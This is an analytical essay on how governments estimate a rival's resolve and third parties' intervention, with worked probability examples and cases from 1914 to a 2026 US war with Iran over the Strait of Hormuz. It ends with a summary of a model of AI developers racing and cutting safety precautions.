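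A newer estimate lies between the two. In *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) tried several definitions and sources and concluded that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked in wars over two centuries. They also found that alliances were less reliable after 1945, especially those with many members, but traced that result to a few closely related cases.

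For a treaty that clearly covers the planned attack, an analyst could reasonably start between 40% and 75%, then adjust for the third party's stakes, speed and expectations. The analyst would need a specific reason to go as low as 14%. These rates are little help in predicting whether a state will lend bases or join sanctions, because the researchers did not count those as fighting.

### Why past wars understate how often help would come

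All of these rates come from wars that someone chose to start. *War Expansion and War Outcome* (Gartner and Siverson, 1996) argues that states starting a war choose targets they expect no one to help. This would explain why most wars do not spread, and it adds another reason why the side that starts a conflict so often wins. It also means that the record contains many weak alliances and few strong ones, because would-be attackers left well-protected states alone.

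This distortion can be large. Suppose there are 100 alliances. In 50 of them the ally would help 90% of the time, and in the other 50 only 30% of the time. Attackers can roughly tell which are which, so they attack 10 countries with firm allies and 40 with doubtful ones. Allies help in 9 of the first group and 12 of the second. A historian would count help in 21 of 50 wars and report a reliability of 42%, although the average across all 100 alliances is still 60%.

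Some evidence suggests that challengers pay attention to a target's allies. Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) describes a study by Leeds and her co-authors of disputes between 1816 and 2000. States whose alliances required close military coordination in peacetime were 23% less likely to be the target of a militarised dispute than those whose alliances required little. An ally's strength mattered more when its foreign policy differed from the target's, and similar policies mattered more when the ally was weak. These correlations fit the idea that attackers avoid targets with dependable allies, but states that coordinate closely may also differ in other ways.

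The size of this correction depends on why the planner is considering this rival. If the planner picked the rival because it looked isolated, the planner resembles the attackers in the record, and the historical rate may be about right. If the crisis arose for some other reason, such as an accident at sea, the rival's allies are probably more reliable than those in the record, and the analyst should raise the estimate of how likely they are to intervene. A planner who compares several possible targets and picks the one that seems most isolated is also likely to underestimate the risk of intervention, because random error will make some targets look more isolated than they are, and the planner is more likely to pick one of those.

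### Whether an ally will lend its bases

The most common question about a challenger's friends is whether they will let its forces operate from their territory. Frederick and colleagues studied this for a possible war between the United States and China. They reviewed earlier research and historical cases, then examined Japan, the Philippines, Singapore, Indonesia and India, and interviewed 28 officials and experts. They concluded that leaders facing a wartime request for access consider their own political survival, their country's security, how granting access would affect the outcome of the war, what neighbouring states will do, and the economy.

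Leaders' fear of losing power can affect whether a country stays out, even when the country itself is in no danger. Rumours in 1967 that the United States was using its air base in Libya to supply Israel set off unrest, and Muammar Gaddafi overthrew the Libyan king in 1969. During the Kosovo conflict, Bulgaria's parliament refused to let ground forces cross the country because some members of the governing coalition threatened to bring the government down.

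The effect on the outcome creates a temptation to free-ride, that is, to enjoy a victory that others have paid for. A simple inequality captures the reasoning. Suppose the host values its preferred side's victory at V, thinks that granting access would raise the chance of victory by d, and expects retaliation to cost it C. Leaving everything else aside, it gains from granting access only if

d × V > C.

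If the United States would win or lose regardless of the host's help, d is close to zero and the host has good reason to refuse. The host is most likely to agree when the result is in doubt and no other base would do. This is one reason to expect cooperation from Japan, whose leaders believe that the United States could not succeed in many regional wars without its bases there. During the Cold War, by contrast, Moroccan officials saw less need for the unpopular American presence in their country once the United States had long-range missiles, satellites, and bases in Spain and Portugal.

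The answers differ considerably between the five countries. Frederick and colleagues' summary of the study, *Greater Conflict-Phase Access to Asia*, lists the factors most likely to decide each country's response.

| Country | What is most likely to decide a wartime request |
|---|---|
| Japan | Its reliance on American protection, and American dependence on Japanese bases |
| Philippines | Fear of Chinese military and economic retaliation, and doubt about whether the United States would defend Philippine territory |
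| Singapore | Fear of losing its position as a trading hub, against its interest in an American counterweight to China and in the rule of law |
| Indonesia | Its policy of nonalignment, fear of Chinese retaliation, and the position of its neighbours in the regional association ASEAN |
| India | Caution towards China, and a long-standing reluctance to join alliances |

A country that grants access in peacetime may not grant it in war. Qatar let American aircraft use its airspace in peacetime but not for air strikes on Islamic State in 2014. Regular peacetime requests may make a host more willing to allow overflights or the movement of supplies during a war, but leaders will decide whether to allow attacks from their territory based on the particular war. RAND's *Fighting Abroad from an Ally's Land* examines the hardest version of the problem, a war over Taiwan in which the host has not been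 attacked.

The political scientist Michael Beckley was more optimistic, writing in 2017 that hosts had granted more than 90% of American requests for bases in emergencies since 1945. An analyst should be careful about applying this figure to a war with China. Diplomats probably avoid requests they expect a host to refuse, and few of the hosts in the record had a neighbour that could punish them as severely as China could.

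Confidence in the state asking for help also matters, because a host that expects retaliation wants to know who will defend it. That confidence can change quickly. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Transatlantic Publics Lose Confidence That Allies Will Help in Event of Attack* cites polls in which the share of Germans who considered the United States a reliable partner fell from 83% in 2022 to 39% in spring 2026. But polls measure public opinion, and a government may act differently.

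### Adding third parties to the running example

Suppose now that if the rival resists, a third party joins it with probability q and adds 40 to the challenger's loss. With p still the chance that the rival yields, the challenge is worth

10p − (1 − p)(30 + 40q).

At p = 0.8 this comes to 2 − 8q. The plan's expected value is +2 if no third party will join, and it falls to zero at q = 0.25. A challenger that is 80% sure its rival will yield should therefore call off the plan if it thinks the chance of outside help is above one in four. The probability of yielding needed to break even rises from 0.75 when nobody will join to 0.875 when the third party is certain to join.

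The same calculation can include several forms of help. At q = 0.25, the third party adds an average of 10 to the loss when the rival resists. A 30% chance of arms supplies that add 20 and a separate 5% chance of open war that adds 80 also add an average of 6 + 4 = 10. The plan again only breaks even, although the third party will probably do nothing.

Small risks also add up when there are several third parties. Suppose there are four, each with a 10% chance of joining and each deciding independently. The chance that all four stay out is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, so the chance that at least one joins is about 34%. This exceeds the 25% limit, even if entrants after the first add nothing to the loss. An official who assessed each country separately could correctly conclude that each would probably stay out, yet miss this combined risk. By the same arithmetic, a state with unreliable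 partners may benefit from signing treaties with several of them, a practice that *International reputation and alliance portfolios* examines.

Third parties rarely decide independently. Frederick and colleagues found that states prefer to join with their neighbours, because a large coalition is more likely to win and its members are harder to punish one by one. Several Central Asian states granted access for American operations in Afghanistan after 2001, and each ran less risk because the others had done the same.

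In the extreme case, the four countries either all join or all stay out, with a 10% chance that they join. The chance of facing at least one of them falls from 34% to 10%, but the challenger then faces all four. If each adds 40 to the challenger's loss, the total loss is 190. The average number of entrants is 0.4 in both cases, so the plan is still worth −1.2, but the risk of disaster is much greater when the countries act together. If one country's entry also persuades others that would have stayed out alone, the average rises and the plan gets worse. It helps to ask which country would move first and which others would follow.

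### Why the two estimates depend on each other

So far p has stayed at 0.8 while q has changed, but in practice they tend to move together, because a rival that expects help is less likely to yield. *Domestic uncertainty, third-party resolve, and international conflict* (2018) starts from a similar premise, that leaders in a crisis have to judge how third parties will respond as well as how resolved their immediate rivals are. In 1914, Germany had to judge both Russia's resolve and whether Britain would stay neutral.

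If the prospect of help lowers the chance of yielding to 0.7 and q is 0.25, the challenge is worth

7 − 0.3 × (30 + 10) = −5.

Raising q to 0.25 alone would have reduced the value by 2, from +2 to 0. Lowering p to 0.7 alone would have reduced it by 4, from +2 to −2. Together they reduce it by 7 rather than 6, because the rival now resists more often and the third party can add to the loss each time. Teams that estimate p and q without talking to each other may miss this. One team may assume the rival is isolated, and the other may assume it has already decided to fight.

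A plan can also fail when p is exactly right. Suppose that in 20 of 100 crises like this one, a third party has secretly promised to help the rival and will keep its word. The rival yields in only 40% of those 20 crises, so it yields in 8 and resists in 12. In the other 80, there is no promise and no help, and the rival yields in 90% of them, so it yields in 72 and resists in 8. Overall, the rival yields in 80 of the 100 crises, so p is still 0.8.

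The third party's entry matters only when the rival resists, and 12 of the 20 rivals that resist have a promise of help, so the correct q is 0.6 and the plan is worth 2 − 4.8 = −2.8. An analyst who knew that third parties make such promises 20% of the time might instead set q at 0.2 and value the plan at 2 − 1.6 = +0.4. The analyst can avoid this mistake by asking what resistance would imply about the help the rival expects.

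The rival may also be wrong about what the third party will do. It may resist because it counts on an ally that then stays out, so the challenger loses 30 rather than 70. Or it may yield without knowing that help was coming. An analyst needs evidence on both the rival's beliefs about the third party, which affect whether it yields, and the third party's actual behavior, which affects how much the challenger loses. For example, a public promise may be enough to make the rival fight even if the ally does not intend to keep it, and the rival may still yield if it does not trust a promise made in secret.

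## How estimates have gone wrong, from 1914 to the 2026 war with Iran

Governments have often misjudged a rival's resolve and a third party's neutrality in the same decision. In most of the cases below, somebody in or near the government had a better estimate at the time, which raises the question of why the government relied on the worse one.

### Berlin on British neutrality, 1914

When Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia in July 1914, Bethmann Hollweg hoped that Britain would stay out of a continental war, or at least hesitate long enough for Germany to defeat France. He had some reason to hope so, because Britain had no treaty that obliged it to fight for France, its cabinet was divided, and it had recently worked with Germany to keep the Balkan wars from spreading. The Kaiser's brother also reported that King George V had told him on 26 July that Britain hoped to stay neutral.

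Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, had reported as early as December 1912 that Britain would not let Germany crush France, and he repeated the warning throughout July 1914. Officials in Berlin thought he was too fond of the English and too easily taken in by them. Late on 29 July Bethmann asked the British ambassador for a promise of neutrality, offering in return not to annex French territory in Europe. That night a telegram from Lichnowsky arrived with Grey's warning that Britain could not stand aside for long if France became involved. Bethmann then urged Vienna to accept mediation, but Russia ordered general mobilisation the next day. German troops entered Belgium on 4 August, and Britain, which had guaranteed Belgian neutrality in 1839, declared war that evening.

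In 1914 the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, hoped Britain would stay neutral, but the army's plan to defeat France by marching through Belgium made that unlikely. The generals cared less than he did about what Britain would do, because they expected to win before its small army could make much difference. Historians still disagree about how far Bethmann believed Britain would stay neutral and how far he simply accepted the risk that it wouldn't.

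### Washington on Chinese entry into Korea, 1950

By late September 1950 American-led forces had routed the North Korean army, and the Truman administration decided to cross the 38th parallel and reunify Korea. It expected China to stay out. China was poor and exhausted by civil war, and American analysts reasoned that it had already missed its best chance to intervene that summer, when South Korea's defenders held only a corner of the peninsula.

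On 3 October 1950, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that China would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. The United States had no embassy in Beijing, so the warning came through the ambassador, whom American officials regarded as too sympathetic to the Communists. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, thought it was a bluff. Two of his Asia specialists, Edmund Clubb and Alexis Johnson, thought it too dangerous to dismiss. Johnson suggested leaving the advance to South Korean troops, because Zhou had indicated that China would not enter the war if only they crossed.

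On 12 October the CIA judged full-scale Chinese intervention possible but not probable that year. Three days later General MacArthur, who commanded the American-led forces, told Truman there was very little chance of it. Chinese troops began crossing the border on 19 October. They attacked within a week, then broke off contact in early November. MacArthur took the lull as a sign that the intervention was limited and launched another offensive. By then about 300,000 Chinese troops were in Korea. They drove his forces back across the parallel and captured Seoul in January 1951.

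Zhou's warning could have been a bluff, but China had also moved several hundred thousand troops to Manchuria, on the Korean border, and American intelligence had noticed. Washington could explain the troops as defensive, and it overestimated how much its promises not to invade China would reassure Beijing.

### Buenos Aires on London and Washington, 1982

When the Argentine junta invaded the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982, it was relying on two forecasts, that Britain would not fight and that the United States would not help Britain. Recent British decisions seemed to support the first. Britain had announced plans to withdraw HMS *Endurance*, its ice patrol ship in the South Atlantic, and sell an aircraft carrier, and a new nationality law left many islanders without full British citizenship. The junta also expected some loyalty from the United States because Argentina had been training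 anti-communist fighters in Central America, which the Reagan administration welcomed.

Only a small group of officers and ministers knew of the plan, so diplomats with long experience of Britain had little chance to object. Reagan gave the clearest warning, but the Argentine fleet was already at sea when he telephoned General Galtieri, the head of the junta, on the eve of the invasion. He told Galtieri that Britain would respond with force and that Argentina's relations with the United States would suffer.

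The United States tried to mediate for most of April, then sided openly with Britain, imposing sanctions on Argentina and supplying the British with missiles and fuel. Argentine forces surrendered on 14 June. The planned naval cuts were evidence of how much Britain would spend to guard the islands in peacetime, but not of how it would respond to an invasion. The junta also attacked before the cuts had taken effect.

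### Moscow on Ukraine and the West, 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 with a force far too small to occupy a country of some 40 million people determined to resist. The plan made sense only if the government in Kyiv collapsed within days and the West did little. Russia had taken Crimea in 2014 almost without fighting and faced only mild sanctions. Europe still depended on Russian gas, President Zelensky's ratings had fallen, and the United States had just withdrawn from Afghanistan in disarray.

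A few Russians with military experience objected in public. Mikhail Khodaryonok, a retired colonel, argued in a Russian military weekly three weeks before the invasion that Ukrainians would fight and that the West would send them weapons on a large scale. Leonid Ivashov, a retired general, also opposed the war. Neither took part in the decision, which Vladimir Putin made with a very small group. Ukraine held Kyiv, and the Russian army withdrew from the area within six weeks. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves and armed Ukraine, and Finland and Sweden joined NATO.

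American intelligence agencies correctly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In November 2021 the director of the CIA, William Burns, flew to Moscow to warn against it, and by early December American officials were describing a Russian plan that involved up to 175,000 troops. On 18 February 2022 President Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to attack. Zelensky complained that such talk was causing panic, and many French and German officials doubted that Putin would order something so costly to Russia. The Americans gave more weight to evidence of Russia's preparations, including supplies of blood for the wounded, which a state that was only bluffing would have less reason to send to the front.

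The American agencies that had judged Russia's intentions correctly still expected Kyiv to fall quickly. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency later told senators that he had questioned Ukraine's will to fight and had been wrong. Judging Ukraine's resolve required different evidence from judging Russia's intentions.

### Two races against overrated rivals

Many of the refugee scientists who urged Britain and the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany was ahead. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Germany had excellent physicists. It soon controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia and a plant in Norway that made heavy water, which is useful for reactors. The refugees had worked with the German physicists and assumed that their former colleagues saw the same possibilities and would get the same support. But in 1942 German officials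 decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war and kept only a modest research programme.

British intelligence had concluded by early 1944 that Germany had no large-scale atomic bomb project. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, wanted firmer proof, and in November 1944 an American scientific mission found it in captured papers in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project that winter because its original purpose was gone, but almost everyone else stayed. Starting the race had been reasonable because a German bomb was possible and would have been a catastrophe. By the time the estimate changed, the United States had other reasons to finish the weapon, including the war with Japan.

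The "missile gap" of the late 1950s was a similar mistake, and the Soviet Union encouraged it. The Soviets tested an intercontinental missile and launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. An American estimate in December 1957 allowed for 500 Soviet missiles by the early 1960s. Later estimates were lower, but Air Force intelligence, whose service wanted more bombers and missiles, argued for higher numbers than the Army and Navy did.

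President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed, partly because spy planes had found so few missile sites. But the flights covered only part of the Soviet Union, and he could not discuss them in public. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed far more of Soviet territory, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. The Kennedy administration kept expanding the American missile force anyway, and the Soviet Union later built up its own.

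### What Trump heard before the war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran from the air, killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and called on Iranians to overthrow their government. Within days Iran had almost stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The strait is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and about a fifth of the world's oil supply passed through it before the war.

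ot.gr's *Trump Knew the Risk of Iran Blocking the Strait of Hormuz*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report from two weeks into the war, describes the warnings. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and so the country's most senior military officer, told President Trump in several briefings that an attack could lead Iran to close the strait. He added that American officials had long expected Iran to use mines, drones and missiles to do it. According to people who knew of the discussions, Trump acknowledged the risk but told his team that Tehran would probably capitulate first. If Iran did try to close the strait, he said, the military could handle it.

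Others gave similar warnings. Israel Hayom's *Trump received a warning on Iran fallout*, summarising a later Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Trump a few days before the war that killing Khamenei would probably bring a more radical government to power, that Iran would quickly close the strait, and that it would strike American partners in the region. Vice President JD Vance argued for more diplomacy first. But the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and some senior officials told Trump that the regime was weaker than it had ever been.

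But Caine also said that American forces could cripple Iran's navy and missile arsenal, and officials at the briefings recalled him and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promising to manage any difficulties. A president who already wanted to act could easily conclude that the danger was real but the military could handle it.

Few people had a chance to press the point. The preparations involved a small group that included Vance, Hegseth and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio. Officials defended keeping the group small as a way to move quickly and prevent leaks. Some senior aides and diplomats who dealt with the Middle East learned from social media and news reports that the bombing had started.

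American officials had also rehearsed this war for years in wargames, exercises in which players make decisions for each side and face the consequences. In the Philadelphia Inquirer's *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, participants said they had repeatedly concluded that Iran would answer a major American attack by closing the Strait of Hormuz. Dennis Ross, a senior official under President Obama, recalled that players focused on the strait first every time. The intelligence agencies agreed with the players, and so did the Iranians, which matters because games with similar players can repeat the same mistake. The Irish Times' *The US has been caught off guard* (2026) reports that Iranian commanders openly threatened American bases in the days before the war, and that the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's elite military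 force, held a naval exercise in the strait and said they were ready to close it.

### Why officials expected Iran to hold back

One reason was the 12-day war of June 2025, in which Israel attacked Iran and the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Iran left the strait open. On 18 February 2026 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, told an interviewer that he was not worried about oil supplies because prices in that war had only "blipped up" before falling back. Other advisers shared this view in private, according to the Deccan Herald.

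But in June 2025 the regime did not face the same threat to its survival as it did after the United States and Israel had killed its leader and called for its overthrow. A precedent from late 2011 had the same flaw. After Iran threatened to close the strait, Obama warned Khamenei in a secret message that interference there would bring a severe military response, and Iran backed down. Ross concluded that Iran would not risk its leaders' survival for the strait. In 2026 the attack on those leaders came first, so Iran could no longer protect them by leaving the strait open. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, told the New York Times that this was the key reason Iran closed it.

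The running example, in which the challenger needs the chance of yielding to be above 0.75, shows how much such a precedent can mislead. Suppose the challenger has no information about resolve and assumes that 50 of 100 such rivals are resolute. All 100 then go through a short war in which their survival is not at stake. If 40 of the resolute rivals and 45 of the irresolute ones show restraint, the chance that a restrained rival will later yield is 45/85, or about 0.53. A new challenge is then worth 40 × 0.53 − 30, or about −9. But a challenger that ignores the difference in stakes may think that only 10 of the resolute rivals would have shown restraint. It then puts the chance of yielding at 45/55, or about 0.82, values the challenge at nearly +3, and goes ahead.

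Venezuela was another misleading precedent. American forces captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid in January 2026, and the rest of his government then cooperated with Washington. Some of Trump's advisers were confident that killing Iran's leaders would likewise bring more pragmatic ones to power. In an essay published by FlaglerLive, the political scientist Monica Duffy Toft argues that clean victories like the Maduro raid make leaders expect the next adversary to be just as manageable. She sees the same overconfidence in Vietnam, where American planners believed that superior firepower would force Hanoi to surrender.

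Iran's government had prepared for the loss of its leaders. In 2005 the Revolutionary Guards adopted the "mosaic defense", a doctrine that spreads command widely so that the forces can keep fighting after a strike kills those leaders (Shuker and Milburn, *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, 2026). Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him and vowed to keep the strait closed. The CIA had told Trump before the war that removing Khamenei could bring other hard-liners to power.

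In June 2025, Rubio told Fox Business that closing the strait would be "economic suicide" for Iran, which exports its own oil through it. This economic argument assumed that Iran's leaders would put oil revenue first even when they were fighting to survive, and that Iran could not stop other countries' ships without stopping its own. Both assumptions turned out to be wrong.

### Mines, drones and the help that did not come

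The second assumption came from the expectation that Iran would close the strait by mining it, which would endanger Iranian tankers as well as Saudi ones. Iran used fewer mines than expected and threatened shipping mainly with missiles and drones, whose crews can choose their targets. Ships carrying Iranian oil kept sailing for weeks, until the United States imposed its own blockade on them in April.

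Toft notes that a few Iranian drone strikes near the strait were enough to convince insurers and shipping companies that the passage was unsafe. Yet when senators asked Admiral Brad Cooper about the threat to the strait in June 2025, shortly before he took over the American command in the Middle East, he talked about mines and minesweeping and did not mention drones. He suggested that the military could deal with a closure in "weeks and months".

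This is harder to excuse because Caine's own list had included drones and missiles, and the Houthis, an Iranian-backed group in Yemen, had already used both to halt shipping in the Red Sea. Kate Bondar, a specialist in Iranian drones at CSIS, told the Irish Times that American planners seemed to have treated drone warfare as unique to Ukraine. The planning for mines still had some value. American attacks on Iranian minelayers may be one reason Iran relied on other weapons at first, and Iran laid dozens of mines during the ceasefire that began in April.

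Reopening the strait by force also proved harder than expected. Pollack, who has run several simulated wars between the two countries, thinks it would take at least one army division on the Iranian coast to hunt down the weapons almost door to door. In July the United States bombed the area around the strait for two weeks. Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* reports that Cooper told the White House the strikes had greatly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships, but that few targets were left. He saw no point in continuing the strikes without a return to full-scale war.

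Trump and his senior officials also seem to have believed that allies would help reopen the strait. In March he asked China, France, Japan, South Korea and Britain to send ships. France promised at least ten warships for the region, according to Kurdistan24's *WSJ: Trump Was Warned Iran Might Close Strait of Hormuz*, but the wider coalition did not form. The Daily Beast's *Gabbard Cornered on Intel Warning to Trump Before He Went to War* reports that Trump spent a weekend seeking support, was turned down, and then declared that the United States did not need help. In late July American and British officials were still discussing a conference to set up a coalition.

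Saudi Arabia's refusal did more immediate damage. In May Trump announced Project Freedom, an operation to escort commercial ships through the strait, and suspended it less than 48 hours later. NBC News reported that the Saudis had refused to let American aircraft use Prince Sultan Air Base or cross Saudi airspace for the mission, and that a call from Trump to the crown prince did not change that. Business Standard's *Denial of airspace by Saudi Arabia made US to halt Project Freedom*, which relays the report, adds that the White House denied having surprised its partners. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US, Saudi Arabia clashed during Iran war over Operation Project Freedom*, the White House responded to the refusal by threatening to withhold missile interceptors from the Saudis. The White House had planned the escorts around a Saudi base, although Saudi Arabia had more to fear from Iranian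 retaliation than the United States did.

Trump expected that the regime would probably give way, that if it held out it would not want to close the strait, and that if it closed the strait anyway the military would reopen it. The plan looked safe because any one of these expectations seemed enough to protect it. If each had a 70% chance of being right and they were independent, all three would be wrong only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time.

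But the three expectations were not independent, because a regime that believes it is fighting for its life is less likely to surrender, more willing to lose oil revenue, and more likely to keep attacking ships under heavy bombardment. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the regime sees the war this way, and that each expectation fails 90% of the time if it does and 10% of the time if it doesn't. Each expectation still has a 70% chance of being right, but all three fail together 0.25 × 0.9³ + 0.75 × 0.1³ = 18% of the time, nearly seven times as often as if they were independent.

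### The White House's reply

The White House denies that Iran caught it unprepared. Its press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that the Pentagon had planned for a closure of the strait for decades and that this planning was part of the administration's preparations well before the war. She also said that the campaign was meant to take away Iran's ability to close the strait. Another spokeswoman, Olivia Wales, said that Trump had known Iran would try to stop shipping and had responded by destroying many mines and more than 40 minelaying vessels.

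Some of the reporting supports this. Before approving the war, Trump and his advisers discussed using naval escorts and ways to force the strait open. Trump also told Wright and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to prepare for a jump in oil prices. Nobody disputes that the White House knew of the risk.

The administration may not have had a plan that would work. Trump did not publicly mention the escorts or government-backed insurance for shipping until more than 48 hours after the war began, and the escorts had still not started in the second week. Two officials familiar with the early planning told NBC News that the administration had underestimated Iran's willingness to close the strait. They also thought it could probably have prevented the closure by placing naval forces there from the outset, as Shuker and Milburn recount. Netanyahu later said of the danger in the strait, "It took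 a while for them to understand how big that risk is." Hegseth admitted that he could not say the Pentagon had expected exactly the response it got, although it had known such a response was possible.

### Did Iran misjudge the Gulf states?

Iran also had to forecast how third parties would react. In the first days of the war it attacked all six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council: Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Several of them had publicly promised not to let anyone use their territory to attack Iran, and Oman had been mediating between Tehran and Washington. Hindustan Times' *By Striking Its Neighbors, Iran Has Deepened the Gulf’s Resolve to Fight*, another Wall Street Journal reprint, explains that Iran apparently hoped to hurt rich states with influence over Trump badly enough that they would press him to stop. Limited Iranian strikes on Qatar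 had helped end the 12-day war in June 2025, so Tehran, like Washington, was applying lessons from that short war to a much bigger one.

Iran's strikes on Arab countries at first looked like a disaster for Iran. A former American official quoted in Jewish Insider's *Iran ‘catastrophically’ miscalculated in striking Arab countries, experts say* (2026) said that Iran had encircled itself more effectively than American diplomacy could have. According to Mint's *Gulf states had a strategy of playing nice with Iran. It failed*, Iran launched about 1,400 missiles and drones at the Emirates alone in roughly the first week. The Iranian president then apologised to the countries his forces had hit, but the attacks continued.

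Two states that had wanted to stay out then joined the fighting. JNS's *UAE pounded Iran with dozens of airstrikes during war* (2026) describes an Emirati air campaign, coordinated with the United States and Israel, that began in the war's early days. Saudi Arabia launched air strikes on Iran in late March, its first known direct attack on the country, according to i24NEWS's *Saudi Arabia, UAE launched direct strikes on Iran during conflict* (2026).

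But over the following months, Iran also got some of the pressure it had wanted. Saudi officials complained to Washington that Emirati strikes on Iranian energy sites invited further attacks on the region's own facilities. Leaders in Qatar and Saudi Arabia sought a diplomatic way out. Saudi Arabia refused to let its bases be used for Project Freedom, and in late July Trump called off a very large attack after partners in the region begged him not to escalate. By June, Gulf confidence in American protection was "deeply shaken", according to *Analysis-Gulf recalibrates as Iran emerges intact from war* (Nakhoul 2026). Saudi Arabia and the Emirates later sent delegations to Khamenei's funeral.

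Iran seems to have misjudged how the Gulf states would first react, and as a result two neighbours launched air strikes against it and it lost much goodwill. It was less wrong about how they would behave once the war dragged on. Nobody can say whether they would have pressed Trump just as hard if Iran had not attacked them, since they had opposed the war before the first missile landed. Saudi Arabia bombed Iran in March and turned away American aircraft in May, so no single probability of "joining" would have described its behaviour.

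Washington misjudged this part of the war as well. The Atlantic Council's *The Gulf that emerges from the Iran war will be very different* (2026) reports that Trump called the attacks on the Gulf states "the biggest surprise" of the conflict. Gabbard had reportedly warned him to expect them.

### How the war stood in December 2026

Trump had promised victory within six weeks. After a ceasefire in April and an interim agreement on 17 June, fighting resumed in July, and a 60-day period for nuclear talks ended on 17 August without a settlement. By late August, the American military had counted 18 combat-related deaths and 756 wounded among its troops, and about 3,000 Iranians had died. Khamenei's son and the Revolutionary Guards remained in control.

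Neither side had yielded by early December. CBS News' *Live Updates* for 4 December reports that Iran was refusing to reopen the strait until the United States met seven conditions, which Iran's top security official called non-negotiable. Trump said he no longer needed a deal because the American blockade, which had turned back 163 vessels, was enough to keep Iran in check. Oil still cost well over 30% more than before the war. American aircraft were still striking Iranian missile sites along the strait, according to International Business Times' *Iran Has Stepped Up Attacks in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

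The two governments disagreed on whether the strait was closed. The American military said its shipping lanes were clear and that more than 4,000 commercial vessels had crossed under its protection in recent months. International Business Times Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* cites tracking data showing 5.4 crossings a day in late November, compared with 84.8 before the war. Trackers can count only ships that broadcast their position, so ships that switch off their transmitters when under threat could explain part of the difference. Independent monitors confirmed at least 17 attacks on ships in November.

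The war may still end on American terms, since the blockade has, by the American military's count, cost Iran tens of billions of dollars in exports. Even then, the original forecast that Iran would give way before it closed the strait would still be wrong.

### Hindsight, and what the failures have in common

Knowing how an event turned out makes the outcome look more predictable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and told some of them how it had ended. Those people rated the outcome they had been told as more likely than other readers did, even when asked to ignore what they knew. This hindsight bias affects every case above. The way the cases were chosen also affects them, because failures produce inquiries and leaks. Officials who gave a warning have good reason to mention it afterwards,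 and warnings that turned out to be wrong are much easier to forget.

The wargames' prediction that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz had looked wrong in June 2025, when Iran left it open after the United States bombed its main nuclear sites. An official who doubted the wargames eight months later therefore had some evidence on his side. It is fairer to ask whether planners could have seen beforehand what made the new case different than whether their estimate failed. In 2026 they could have, because their own plan included killing Iran's leaders and calling for the regime's fall.

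| Type of failure | Examples | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror-imaging: assuming that a rival weighs costs and aims as one would oneself | "Economic suicide" in 2026; European doubts in 2022 that Putin would invade; fear of a German bomb | Analysts call an action irrational for the rival but have no evidence of what its leaders value most |
| False analogy | Venezuela as a model for Iran; Crimea as a model for Kyiv | Planners keep citing one recent success, and nobody has listed how the new case differs |
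| Changed stakes | Iran's restraint in June 2025; Britain's planned naval cuts before the Falklands invasion | The plan threatens something that the rival did not stand to lose in the earlier case |
| Wishful chains of assumptions | Iran will give way, or will not dare to close the strait, or the military will reopen it | Each hopeful assumption is there to cover for another, and one fact about the rival would defeat them all |
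| Dissent heard and set aside | Lichnowsky in 1914; Clubb and Johnson in 1950; Caine and Gabbard in 2026 | Leaders can repeat the warning, but nobody has moved forces, changed the timetable or prepared a branch (a plan for the case that the assumption fails) because of it |

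## What the United States and China assume about each other in the AI race

A government deciding how fast to develop AI has to guess how far along its rival is, how much danger the rival will accept, and whether the rival would slow down if the government did. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that compete to build the first transformative AI and can gain speed by cutting safety precautions. In this model, the danger can grow as the teams learn more about each other's progress, so better intelligence about a rival does not always improve safety.

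### Trading safety for speed

In this model, each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. With probability s the winner's AI works safely, which is worth 1 to the winner. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. If another team wins safely, the losers get 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, cutting safety rarely changes who wins, because capability matters more than risk-taking.

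Suppose two teams have e = 1 and μ = 2, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If both teams start at full safety and one cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/2 = 0.005. It would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs a 1% risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to reduce its safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

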